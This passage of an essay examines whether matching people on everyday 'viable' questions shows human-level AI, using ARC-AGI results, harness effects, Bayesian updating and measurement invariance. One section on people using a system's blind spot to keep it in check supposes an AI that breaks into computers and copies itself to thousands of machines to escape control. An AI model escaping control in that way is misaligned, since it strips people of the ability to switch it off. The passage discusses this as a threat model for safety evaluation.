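For o3 without code, the better of the two results is 77.1 percent, but this is the right figure only if the numerical version is fair. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest that a fair interface should not add or hide information about the task. Rows of numbers contain the same grid as the image, but with them the model does not have to find the cells. The numbers also put the colours in an order, which can suggest patterns that people looking at the image would never see. Trying ten interfaces on a machine but only one on people gives the machine an advantage.

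Testers can also treat machines unfairly in simpler ways. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that people often get instructions and practice trials, while models get the task without examples. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging non-humans against an inflated idea of human competence. For example, a tester might expect near-perfect answers from a machine while excusing people's mistakes as lapses. Jilk's protocol largely avoids both problems, because people and machines see the same page and his standard is people's actual scores, which reflect their lapses.

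### Are human tests too human?

Even in a suitable format, a human test covers only what people can do. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, argues that people are not general intelligences, because a general agent can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and people fall far short of this. He cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who imagines cutting the million or so fibres of an optic nerve and reconnecting them in a random but fixed order. The brain would receive the same information as before, but LeCun is sure it would never learn to see as well. People also struggle to think in four dimensions. On Yampolskiy's definition, a machine could match a person on every viable question and still not be general. It could also fail many of these questions and still have abilities that no person could acquire.

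*Beyond the Imitation Game*, a summary of a paper on the same theme, makes a related objection. As machines learn more independently, they may develop goals and ways of thinking unlike ours. Resemblance to people would then become a worse measure of intelligence as the machines became more capable.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo object to IQ tests for machines partly because a small program from 2003 scored relatively well on many of them. They would rather derive tests from a mathematical definition of an ability, so that people, animals and machines could all take them. But when researchers tried an early prototype of such a test, giving people and some standard learning algorithms the same exercises through different interfaces, people did not clearly do better. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo took this as a sign that the prototype didn't measure intelligence properly. That seems right, but it means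 they were already confident that people were more intelligent than the algorithms, and were still using human performance to check whether the universal test worked.

Given these objections, a machine that does worse than people on viable questions has fallen short of human breadth but may still have general intelligence in Yampolskiy's sense. Jilk claimed only the shortfall in breadth. Testers also have a practical reason to use human questions, because people have to write them and recognise a good answer. Beger and colleagues argue that someone who works with a machine will also want to know whether it uses concepts that people understand.

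### Would people find the blind spot?

Jilk argues that if a system has a blind spot that people don't have, people will find it and use it to keep the system in check. On this view, human abilities are the relevant standard because people would have to outwit the machine, whether or not human cognition is the best or most general kind.

The argument is plausible for a system that resembles people but is weaker in some important respect. It is less convincing for a system with very uneven abilities, because people have to find the blind spot and act on it before the system does serious harm. Yampolskiy argues that a system can be dangerous without being general if it surpasses people in a few strategic areas. A system that was excellent at breaking into computers might copy itself to thousands of machines before anyone discovered that it was bad at reading diagrams. Jilk partly concedes this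 by leaving systems that could escape control without human-like cognition outside the scope of his protocol, so a low score does not show that a system is safe.

Many blind spots would also be useless to anyone trying to regain control of a system. People would have a much better chance of switching it off if it couldn't tell when someone was lying to it than if it didn't know that people can't separate their ring fingers in a certain position, which nobody could exploit. Jilk's sample questions include working out a character's motives in a short story, and a warning system should give such questions more weight than questions about fingers.

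## How have machines done on questions that most people can answer?

Machines have overtaken the average human tester on all three generations of ARC, faster each time. They took about five years on the first set of puzzles, about nine months on the second, and less than six months on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Results on other everyday questions are harder to interpret, mainly because so few people were tested on them.

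### The questions Jilk had in mind

Jilk suggested arithmetic, word problems, Winograd sentences and matrices as material for challenges. Machines could do one of these before he published, and they could do the rest, at least in some form, by the end of 2023.

A Winograd sentence contains a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the word "it" means the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it mean the suitcase. By 2019 a language model had answered about 90 percent of the best-known set correctly, which is close to what people score.

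Arithmetic was oddly difficult for language models. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got only about one in ten five-digit sums right. The weakness stopped mattering much in 2023, when chatbots began to write and run code for their calculations.

The usual benchmark for word problems was GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in October 2021. OpenAI's best method at the time solved roughly 55 percent, and GPT-4 solved 92 percent in March 2023. OpenAI's researchers thought that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. This is an example of the proxy assumption, and they didn't test it on any students.

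In a matrix problem, the solver finds the rule behind a grid of figures and supplies the missing figure. Psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles reported in 2023 that GPT-3 outscored their undergraduates on matrices made of digits. Jilk's questions are images, however, and models had trouble with images for longer. As late as 2025, OpenAI's o3 solved far fewer of Beger and colleagues' puzzles when they were presented as pictures than when they were presented as rows of numbers.

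### Two tests with few people behind them

GAIA, which researchers at Meta, Hugging Face and elsewhere released in November 2023, has 466 questions that are simple in concept but take several steps, such as finding a web page and then reading a figure from it. People scored 92 percent, and GPT-4 with plug-ins scored 15 percent. The human figure comes from the annotators who checked the questions, two for each question, so it is an average success rate per question, not any one person's score. By autumn 2025, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 75 percent of the public questions in tests at Princeton University.

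SimpleBench (2024) consists of multiple-choice trick questions about everyday situations. Nine people averaged 83.7 percent, and the best model at the time scored about 42 percent. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4 percent, about 7 points below the human average. Nine people are too few to draw a strong conclusion from this gap. If individual scores vary by about 13 points, as in the earlier example with weakly correlated answers, the human average is uncertain by about 4 points either way.

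Both machine scores are also a year older than the models that now lead on ARC. They show that people were ahead in 2025, but they are poor evidence of whether people are still ahead in December 2026.

### From 3 percent to 91 on ARC-AGI-2

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-coded operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Language models did worse. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), noted that they took four years to go from 0 percent with GPT-3 to 5 percent with GPT-4o. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7 percent within a $10,000 budget and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing.

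The lower of these scores was already above the 64.2 percent that online workers had averaged on the public evaluation puzzles. It was still more than 20 points below the two people who had sat the private set and scored 97 and 98. A model had reached their level by June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5 percent. So on the same generation of puzzles, "human level" could mean two dates as much as eighteen months apart, depending on whether the reference was an average worker or a strong individual. (The groups did different puzzles from the same family, so the comparison is approximate.)

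ARC-AGI-2 put the machines back near zero, but not for long.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Best models | About 3% |
| November 2025 | Winning competition entry | 24% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 53% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 96% |
| December 2026 | Winning competition entry | 91% |

The competition entries and the commercial models face different hidden puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* gives the 2025 winner's score and its cost of $0.20 per puzzle, and ARC Prize's *Results* gives the two commercial scores from 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the foundation announced the latest winner, Yi-Chia Chen, on December 4. Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, scored 91.25 percent, and three other teams also passed the 85 percent required for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records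 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score for Chen.

Competition systems run offline on limited hardware, so these results did not require a giant model in a company's data centre. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 percent on the competition's public leaderboard, using four graphics processors for twelve hours. Several copies of an openly available language model each write a program to turn the first grid into the second and test it on the examples. The system then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. A much smaller model, with only 76 million parameters and trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent.

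Nobody has measured how many people could do as well as the winner, but the normal model gives a rough estimate. With the lower estimate of the human average, 53 percent, and a correlation of 0.2 between the tendencies to solve different puzzles, about 1 person in 200 can expect to score 91 percent or more. At a correlation of 0.4, it is about 1 in 16. A person one standard deviation above average would score about 72 percent in the first case and 82 percent in the second. On these assumptions, the winning entry scores higher than both the average person and a moderately bright one, although some people surely still do better.

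### What an ARC-AGI-3 score measures

A score on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to interpret, because it combines success with economy. In the foundation's example of a five-level game, the first level counts for one fifteenth of the score and the last for five fifteenths. Suppose a machine completes the first four levels, taking twice the baseline number of actions on each (and so earning 25 percent), and fails the last. It has completed 80 percent of the levels, but its score is

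$$\frac{1+2+3+4}{15}\times 25\% \approx 17\%$$

To save money, the foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This has little effect on scores, since a model that finished the level at that point would earn only 4 percent.

When the games came out in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent.

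### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI found the 7.8 percent puzzling in a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the result to the harness. The model reasons privately before each action, and the official harness discarded that reasoning after every move. The model could see its past actions and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part, so the model lost its early moves.

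OpenAI changed both things. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced deletion with "compaction", in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model generated a sixth as much text. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

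The 38.3 percent comes from the public games, while the official 7.8 and Claude Opus 5's 30.2 come from the semi-private ones, which are harder. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* put all three figures side by side, but the fair comparison for the 38.3 is 13.3. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Opus 5 remained open.

OpenAI also estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but this one is plausible because it lies below the ceiling of about 67 percent that the games with full results imply. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore behind the average tester with either harness, though much closer with the two settings.

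### Why ARC Prize preferred a plain harness

The foundation gave models so little help because it wanted to know how a system copes with a problem that nobody prepared it for, as a member of the public has to at the test centre. It told the model only that it was playing a game and should try to win. A harness can contain the answers, and the foundation showed this by releasing one that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves. Other harnesses contain only hints about strategy, but part of the score still comes from the engineer's work.

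The foundation also tested, on the whole public set, harnesses that researchers had built with three of the public games in view. On a version of the game TR87, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent. On BP35, the model scored 0 with and without the harness. The foundation concluded that gains from such harnesses do not carry over to games their designers have not seen.

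Its own example doesn't quite support that. TR87 was not one of the three games either, so the harness carried over very well to at least one new game. The test does show that the gains were erratic, but BP35 is a hard case, since most people failed it too.

The first half of the result matters at least as much for the matching argument. The model scored 0 on TR87, but close to the maximum with different software around it. Anyone who had applied Jilk's last step to the 0 would have concluded that the model lacked an ability it evidently had.

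In his reply to OpenAI, Chollet sensibly ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer, provided that the tester reports the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue". By September the official leaderboard included results from both a Standard harness and a Provider Adapter, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long histories.

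### 62.7 or 99.9 percent

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. ARC Prize tested it and reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. The higher-scoring run cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels. It wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan.

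OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9 percent. Many reports contrasted this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores came from different harnesses as well as different models. With the Standard harness for both models, the score still rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in two months, which is remarkable. Constantin also notes that, in the foundation's results, Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Being able to build on earlier work evidently helped Astra more than extra thinking at each move.

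Later models show the same pattern.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard scores for the last three models are from Faisal. ARC Prize's results table lists 97.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but the leaderboard uses only the Standard harness and the adapter, so 97.7 must be the adapter score. The choice of harness changes which model wins, since GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 2 points with the adapter but trails Fable 5.2 by 11 without it.

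The foundation's worry about parity is serious when comparing companies, but the adapter is the fairer test when comparing a model with a person, because people at the test centre remembered what they had been thinking a moment before. A person in the position of a model with the Standard harness would have her train of thought erased after every move and be left with a notebook. She would do worse, and nobody would treat her score as a measure of how well she learns games.

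The dispute matters less if the reference person is the average tester. All the Standard scores in the table are above OpenAI's estimate of 48 percent, though Gemini 4 Argon's is only just above it, and the models were playing harder games than the ones behind the estimate. The dispute matters a great deal if the reference is the foundation's own baseline, which probably no individual in the human study could have matched throughout. The best models reach that baseline with the adapter, but no model comes near it without one.

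Some harnesses do much more than store a model's earlier thoughts. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write a program that predicts the result of each action. The harness checks the program against every move so far, uses it to search for a plan, and stops the plan at the first wrong prediction. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2 percent on the public games with this harness, compared with 58.7 percent in an ordinary coding harness, and finished all 25, including BP35. On the ten hardest games, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9 percent with the program and 58.8 percent with prose notes instead. To get the same help, a person would need a computer, time to program a copy of the game, and permission to practise on the copy without the moves counting.

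### Where people may still be ahead

Many current models still do worse than the average person. In ARC Prize's table, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. The October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78 percent on ARC-AGI-2, well above the human average, but only 6 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The harness may partly explain the low scores. Even so, only the leading models have passed people on these tests.

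Judging the leading models requires newer tests, whose human figures are often unhelpful. *DiG-bench* (2026) contains 70 text games whose rules the player has to discover by experiment. When it came out in August, the strongest model won 71.4 percent of the games overall and only 40 percent in the two hardest tiers. For each game, at least one person won on a first encounter, which gives people a panel score of 100 percent under the most lenient threshold possible. This score doesn't show whether the average player would do better or worse than the model. The gap between the best models and the panel has since narrowed. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, won 19 of the 21 public games with the basic harness and all 21 with their own.

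On MazeBench, where players explore a large maze and collect gems, GPT-6 Astra scored below the median of the top 50 human players when it ran in OpenAI's ordinary coding harness, and matched that median when it ran with Schema. A model that scores below this median might still beat nearly everyone else who tried.

BrainBench, a set of brainteasers meant to expose gaps in models' common sense, has no formal human baseline. The results of Ying and colleagues are a reason to check whether its questions are as easy for people as they look, though they may well be. Until a sample of people has been tested on BrainBench, a model's mistakes on it can reveal odd weaknesses but can't establish that the model does worse than people.

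The ARC Prize Foundation has moved on to ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. Faisal reports that the new test will require new ideas, not just the application of known ones. Most people may find that hard too. If so, the questions would not be viable in Jilk's sense, and a machine could fail them without doing worse than an ordinary person.

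## What does it show if a machine matches people?

A machine that matches people on viable, novel questions is more likely to have human-level capabilities, but a single match raises the probability only moderately. Several matches on very different kinds of question are much stronger evidence. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how often a machine without human-level capabilities would do equally well. That may happen quite often, because a machine can score well on a test without the broad ability that the same score would indicate in a person.

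### One pass and one failure

Jilk wanted observers to start with a prior probability that a system is at human level and to revise it after each challenge. The prior depends partly on how the system performs on baseline questions its designers have already seen. It also depends on a judgement about the system's mechanisms and training, because a system could get a perfect baseline score by looking up every answer in a database. Jilk thought a promising system might deserve a prior of 10 to 20 percent.

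Suppose the prior probability that a system is at human level is 15 percent, and that a human-level system passes a challenge 90 percent of the time and a lesser system 40 percent of the time. A pass could mean scoring at least as high as the human average. Jilk did not give pass rates, so these are only for illustration. Of 1,000 systems, 150 are at human level, and 135 of those pass. Of the other 850, 340 pass. A system that passes therefore has a 135 in 475 chance of being at human level, or about 28 percent. Of the 525 systems that fail, 15 are at human level, or about 3 percent.

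So confidence falls sharply after a failure and rises moderately after a pass, as Jilk wanted. This is because human-level systems rarely fail, while lesser ones pass fairly often. Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and each failure divides them by 6, so one failure cancels slightly more than two passes. After $k$ independent passes, the odds that the system is at human level are

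$$\frac{0.15}{0.85}\times 2.25^{k}$$

Five passes give odds of about 10 to 1, which is a probability of 91 percent.

The result depends heavily on how often lesser systems pass. If they passed 80 percent of the time, five passes would raise confidence only to 24 percent. If they passed 10 percent of the time, a single pass would raise it to 61 percent. Most doubts about what a pass means amount to reasons to think that lesser systems pass often.

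### Five challenges in one format

The 91 percent figure is based on the assumption that a lesser system has the same 40 percent chance of passing each challenge, regardless of its results on the others. This is unrealistic if the challenges resemble each other. Suppose that 30 percent of lesser systems were trained on one format, such as puzzles with coloured grids, and pass 90 percent of challenges in it, while the rest pass about 19 percent. The average is still 40 percent, so the first pass raises confidence to 28 percent as before. But about nine in ten of the lesser systems that pass twice have this training, and because they pass as often as human-level systems do, further challenges in that format won't help distinguish specially trained systems from human-level ones.

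| Number of passes | Confidence if the challenges are independent | Confidence if all are in one format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 47% | 35% |
| 3 | 67% | 37% |
| 5 | 91% | 37% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 37% |

On these assumptions, two passes in unrelated formats are stronger evidence than ten in the same format. Jilk seems to have had this in mind, since he wanted different people to devise the challenges and made the rise in confidence depend on the challenges being diverse.

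Testers need a way to judge whether two challenges differ. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test that the ARC Prize Foundation used for its games. If a single program could solve two games and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. This test would be harder to apply to Jilk's questions, because nobody has a short program for a problem like getting into a locked house.

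### Preparation for the test

Jilk used the term "test protocol engineering" for building a system around the demands of a particular test. The designers work out how to solve that kind of problem and put their solution into the software, which means much of the intelligence behind the score is theirs. Jilk tried to prevent this by keeping the questions secret and requiring exactly the same system, with the same data and training, to face every challenge.

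These precautions may not be enough, because a new question can have a familiar format. The private ARC puzzles were novel in Jilk's sense, but developers could still prepare for them if they closely resembled the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method in which a model generates more puzzles of the same kind, solves them and checks the solutions, and the developer then trains it on the successful reasoning. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, which may leave the model with little to work out during the test.

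The foundation believes this has happened with the first two versions of ARC, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the puzzles as grids of digits. The prompt did not mention ARC or explain which digit stood for which colour, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. Picking two of the ten colours at random would give a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right.

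Gemini 3's training data almost certainly included ARC material, but this doesn't show how much the material helped. The public puzzles had been online since 2019, so a model trained on web pages could have learned the colour code without anyone preparing it for the test. Knowing the code also does little to help find the rule behind a new puzzle. The evidence is consistent with either intensive practice or ordinary familiarity.

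People benefit from practice too. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat cites the College Board's figure that 20 hours of practice raises scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, by 115 points. A language model can train on far more practice material than anyone could study in that time. When such a model and an unpractised person get the same score, the person probably had to work out more during the test.

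Competition entries are openly prepared for the test. Frieder describes an ARC-AGI-3 entry that scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard, and Faisal reports that the eventual winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 percent. Frieder's agents test ideas about a game's rules with short runs of actions, and they keep files of confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable scripts. Nobody trained the model on the test games, so the agents had to learn each game as they played it. But the designers had chosen how the agents would explore and keep records, which is part of what the games are supposed to test. The same score from a model that nobody had adapted to the games would be stronger evidence of general ability.

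The foundation has tried to make preparation harder. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, which share few mechanics with the public games. A company could still train a model on thousands of its own games in a similar style. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, so even a good score on the private games may partly reflect preparation.

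### Does one success predict others?

Because of the general factor, a person who does well on unfamiliar puzzles will probably also do well on a vocabulary test, so a tester who measures one ability learns something about the others. Roitblat doubts that this works for machines. Intelligence tests rely on easily scored traits that tend to accompany intelligence in people, such as a large vocabulary. A model's vocabulary depends on its designers' choices, so it is a poor guide to how well the model reasons.

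Even so, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. It explained about 66 percent of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50 percent they give for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found 90 percent, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

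These figures don't show that abilities are more unified in machines than in people. In a group of children aged 5 to 12, almost all abilities correlate because the older children are better at nearly everything. Newer models also tend to be better than older ones. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Some of what remains may come from shared training text, or from companies working to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning expertise the models acquired in training.

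The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that it explained 92 percent of the variance on four benchmarks among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained 64 percent among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a decline.

More importantly, a general factor describes how models differ from each other, so models can show a strong one and still all share a weakness. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. OpenAI's GPT 5.3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics question in the analysis right. But all the models scored close to chance on mental rotation, which requires telling a rotated shape from its mirror image, and even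 the best models struggled with matrix problems.

A child with perfect mathematics scores who could only guess on rotation tasks would be very unusual. The researchers shrank the images to 512 by 512 pixels, which may have made the spatial tasks harder for the models, and companies have since released stronger ones. But the results show that a tester could go badly wrong by assuming that a machine's abilities are linked in the way a child's are.

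The same caution applies to higher scores. As EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026, neither of GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 settles whether the model meets OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, which is about economically valuable work.

This problem affects Jilk's protocol less than a single benchmark, because the protocol measures breadth directly by asking many kinds of question. But no set of questions can cover every ability. When a person takes the test, the general factor lets the tester make a reasonable guess about the abilities the set leaves out. With a machine, the tester has to include more kinds of question to be equally confident.

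### Are people and machines taking the same test?

Even on a single test, a person's score and a machine's are only comparable if the test has measurement invariance. Researchers can check this by looking at how answers depend on the underlying trait. Sühr and colleagues use this model:

$$X_i=\alpha_i+\lambda_i\,\xi+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the score on question $i$, $\xi$ is the trait, $\alpha_i$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the score depends on the trait. Researchers estimate the loadings separately for people and for models. If a question's loading differs between the two groups, the question does not measure the same thing in the same way in both.

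*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the models' factor loadings differed substantially from people's. But personality tests ask about habits and feelings, so we can infer little about puzzles from this result. There seems to be no comparable study of ability tests, so the evidence about them is only indirect.

One indirect check is whether machines and people find the same questions hard, as they should if the questions work in the same way for both. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, treated 21 models as if they were a class of students and compared them with real students on four sets of exam questions. The rank correlation between difficulty for models and difficulty for students was only 0.13 on a medical licensing exam and 0.39 on SAT mathematics, with values around 0.3 on two tests of reading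 and language. (A correlation of 1 would mean the same order of difficulty, and 0 would mean no relation.)

Other comparisons also suggest that difficulty for people is often a poor guide to difficulty for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports little or no positive correlation, in most datasets, between difficulty for models and human measures such as experts' ratings. Tan and colleagues found mostly positive but small correlations within each task between difficulty for children and for models. Compared with the models, children were relatively good at addition and poor at fractions. Children also found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, while the reverse was true for the models.

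When the order of difficulty differs between people and a machine, the mix of questions can determine which scores higher. Suppose a child answers 90 percent of addition questions and 50 percent of fraction questions correctly, while a model answers 80 percent of each. On a test with equal numbers of both, the model scores 80 percent and the child 70. If nine questions in ten are addition, the child scores 86 percent and the model 80. Reporting only one of these results gives a misleading picture of both the child and the model.

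The low correlations partly reflect how easy the exams were for the models. About three-quarters of the medical exam's questions were each answered correctly by at least nine in ten models, so difficulty for the models varied too little to compare well with difficulty for the students. The mismatch in difficulty was also mostly on questions that students found hard. Of the third of questions that students found easiest, no more than 1.3 percent on any exam were too hard for most of the models.

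This supports Jilk's use of viable questions, because it suggests that questions easy for people are seldom hard for most models, at least in exams. But if most models can answer such questions, including many models that nobody considers human-level, then answering them is weak evidence of human-level capabilities. For a similar reason, Jilk excluded questions that almost everyone can answer, but his upper limit depends on how well people do, not on how well weaker machines do.

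### The same answer by another method

Roitblat's main objection is that a correct answer does not reveal how the system found it. Although a system with general intelligence would pass the test, concluding that a system has general intelligence because it passed is a logical error called affirming the consequent.

In one example, Roitblat asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. A person may notice that each domino covers one square of each colour and that the missing corners are the same colour, so the answer must be no. A computer could reach the same answer by trying every arrangement. But on a much larger board, the person could still answer immediately, while the computer would run out of time. A tester who suspects that a machine uses a narrow method can therefore sometimes confirm it by changing the question.

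Roitblat is right that a pass proves nothing by itself, but under Jilk's scheme a pass only has to raise confidence. In the example above, it raises confidence from 15 to 28 percent because lesser systems pass less often than human-level ones. The possibility that a machine passed by another method weakens this evidence only to the extent that lesser systems are likely to have such a method.

How likely that is depends on the test. For ARC, Roitblat imagines a program that generates every grid pattern consistent with the test's basic concepts. People then label the patterns with the rules they illustrate, and the model only has to report those labels. This is hard to take literally, since even a three-by-three grid can have a billion patterns in ten colours, and most would need to be ruled out. Training on millions of generated puzzles is a more realistic version of the same idea. Both versions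 fit ARC-AGI-3 less well, because GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of private games as it discovered them.

McPherson (2021) takes a more favourable view of testing in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*. He argues that if a system faces a range of tasks that its creators did not know in advance, researchers can show statistically that its results predict its performance on future tests. If the results are predictive, how the machine solves the tasks hardly matters for a warning system like Jilk's, because a machine that keeps outwitting people is dangerous either way.

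McPherson did not present any data on machines, and in the ARC results, success on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles did not at first carry over to the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.2 roughly matched the average tester on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, but when ARC-AGI-3 came out three months later, the newer GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 percent. The harness and the strict scoring explain only part of the drop.

### New questions from the sceptics

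Jilk argues that people who dismiss a machine's pass should write their own viable questions and show that the machine does badly on them. This is reasonable, because their objections imply that such questions exist. If a machine does well only because of preparation, it should do badly when the format is unfamiliar. If its strength in some abilities doesn't indicate strength in others, as it does in people, testers should be able to find an ability that lags behind.

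The ARC series is the closest thing to a trial of this rule, with the foundation as the sceptic, and its scepticism proved right twice. Soon after o3 passed the average worker's score on the first version, the best models scored about 3 percent on the second, although people succeeded in more than half of their attempts. With the pass rates above, the pass raises confidence from 15 percent to 28 percent, and the failure that follows lowers it to 6 percent. Models later caught up with people on the second version, but then failed on the third.

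Each time, however, newer models overtook the average tester. These don't count as three passes under Jilk's rule, which requires the same system to face every challenge. The later models could also have trained on the new formats once they were public. GPT-6.2 is a better case because it has beaten the average tester on both the second and third versions. Two passes would raise confidence to 47 percent if the formats were unrelated, or to 35 percent if they were effectively the same. The right figure is probably in between, because puzzles and games make different demands but both use coloured grids and the same few basic concepts.

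Sceptics are also finding it harder to keep the questions easy for people. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a person takes about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second. In the third version, most players failed to finish most of the public games. A game that most players fail to finish is not a viable question, so under Jilk's rule a sceptic could not count a machine's failure at it.

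Roitblat defends critics who ask for new tests against the charge of moving the goalposts. He thinks they are recognising that a system can solve a problem without general intelligence. Jilk's rule is a useful compromise because it allows any number of new tests, as long as most people can pass them.

The rule should also require persistent sceptics to announce their challenges in advance and publish every result. A human-level system that passes 90 percent of challenges has an 88 percent chance of failing at least one of 20. If it passes 18 and fails two, reporting all the results raises confidence that it is human-level from 15 percent to more than 99.9 percent, while reporting only the failures lowers it to about half a percent.

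They should also make sure that the harness is fair, since OpenAI tripled a model's score by changing two settings.

The foundation currently has no published test on which the average person beats the leading models. That is evidence in the machines' favour, because the foundation has looked hard for one, with its own game studio and hundreds of human testers. But it has looked mainly among abstract puzzles and games. Jilk's questions about locked doors and the motives of characters in stories are cheaper to write, and a sceptic could put them to the current models and a few hundred paid respondents.

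## How could the proxy assumption be tested?

A convincing test of the proxy assumption would need about 100 new questions and 800 people, each answering every question. Nobody seems to have run such a test, but researchers could already resolve part of the issue using existing records.

### A study with two samples

Jilk sketched some of this study himself when he recommended testing new people after the screening, with the same graders for them and the machine. But his plan has no way of identifying who is bright or motivated. A fuller version could go like this:

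1. Five authors, working separately, write 40 questions each, with rubrics.
2. One thousand people answer 20 questions each, so that every question gets 100 answers. The tester keeps 20 viable questions from each author.
3. Eight hundred new people take a separate reasoning test and then answer all 100 questions, in two supervised sessions.
4. Before they see the questions, a random half learn that they will earn a bonus if their total score is high.
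5. The tester compares the scores of the bright people in the bonus group with the average score of everyone in the other group.

Because the bonus is offered at random, any difference between the two halves beyond chance is due to the offer. The bonus should depend on the total score, and participants should have enough time for every question, so that nobody gains by skipping the hard ones.

The free reasoning test by Condon and Revelle could identify the bright participants. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes two of its parts, which contain 9 number and letter series and 16 verbal problems. "Bright" could mean between half and one and a half standard deviations above average, or about 24 people in 100. The average should come from the 800 participants, because most of Condon and Revelle's original sample were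 students. The tester should also write new variants of the problems, since the originals are public.

The questions must come from several authors because one author's questions may suit people who think like her. With five authors, the tester can see whether someone who does well on one author's questions also does well on the others'.

### How many questions and people

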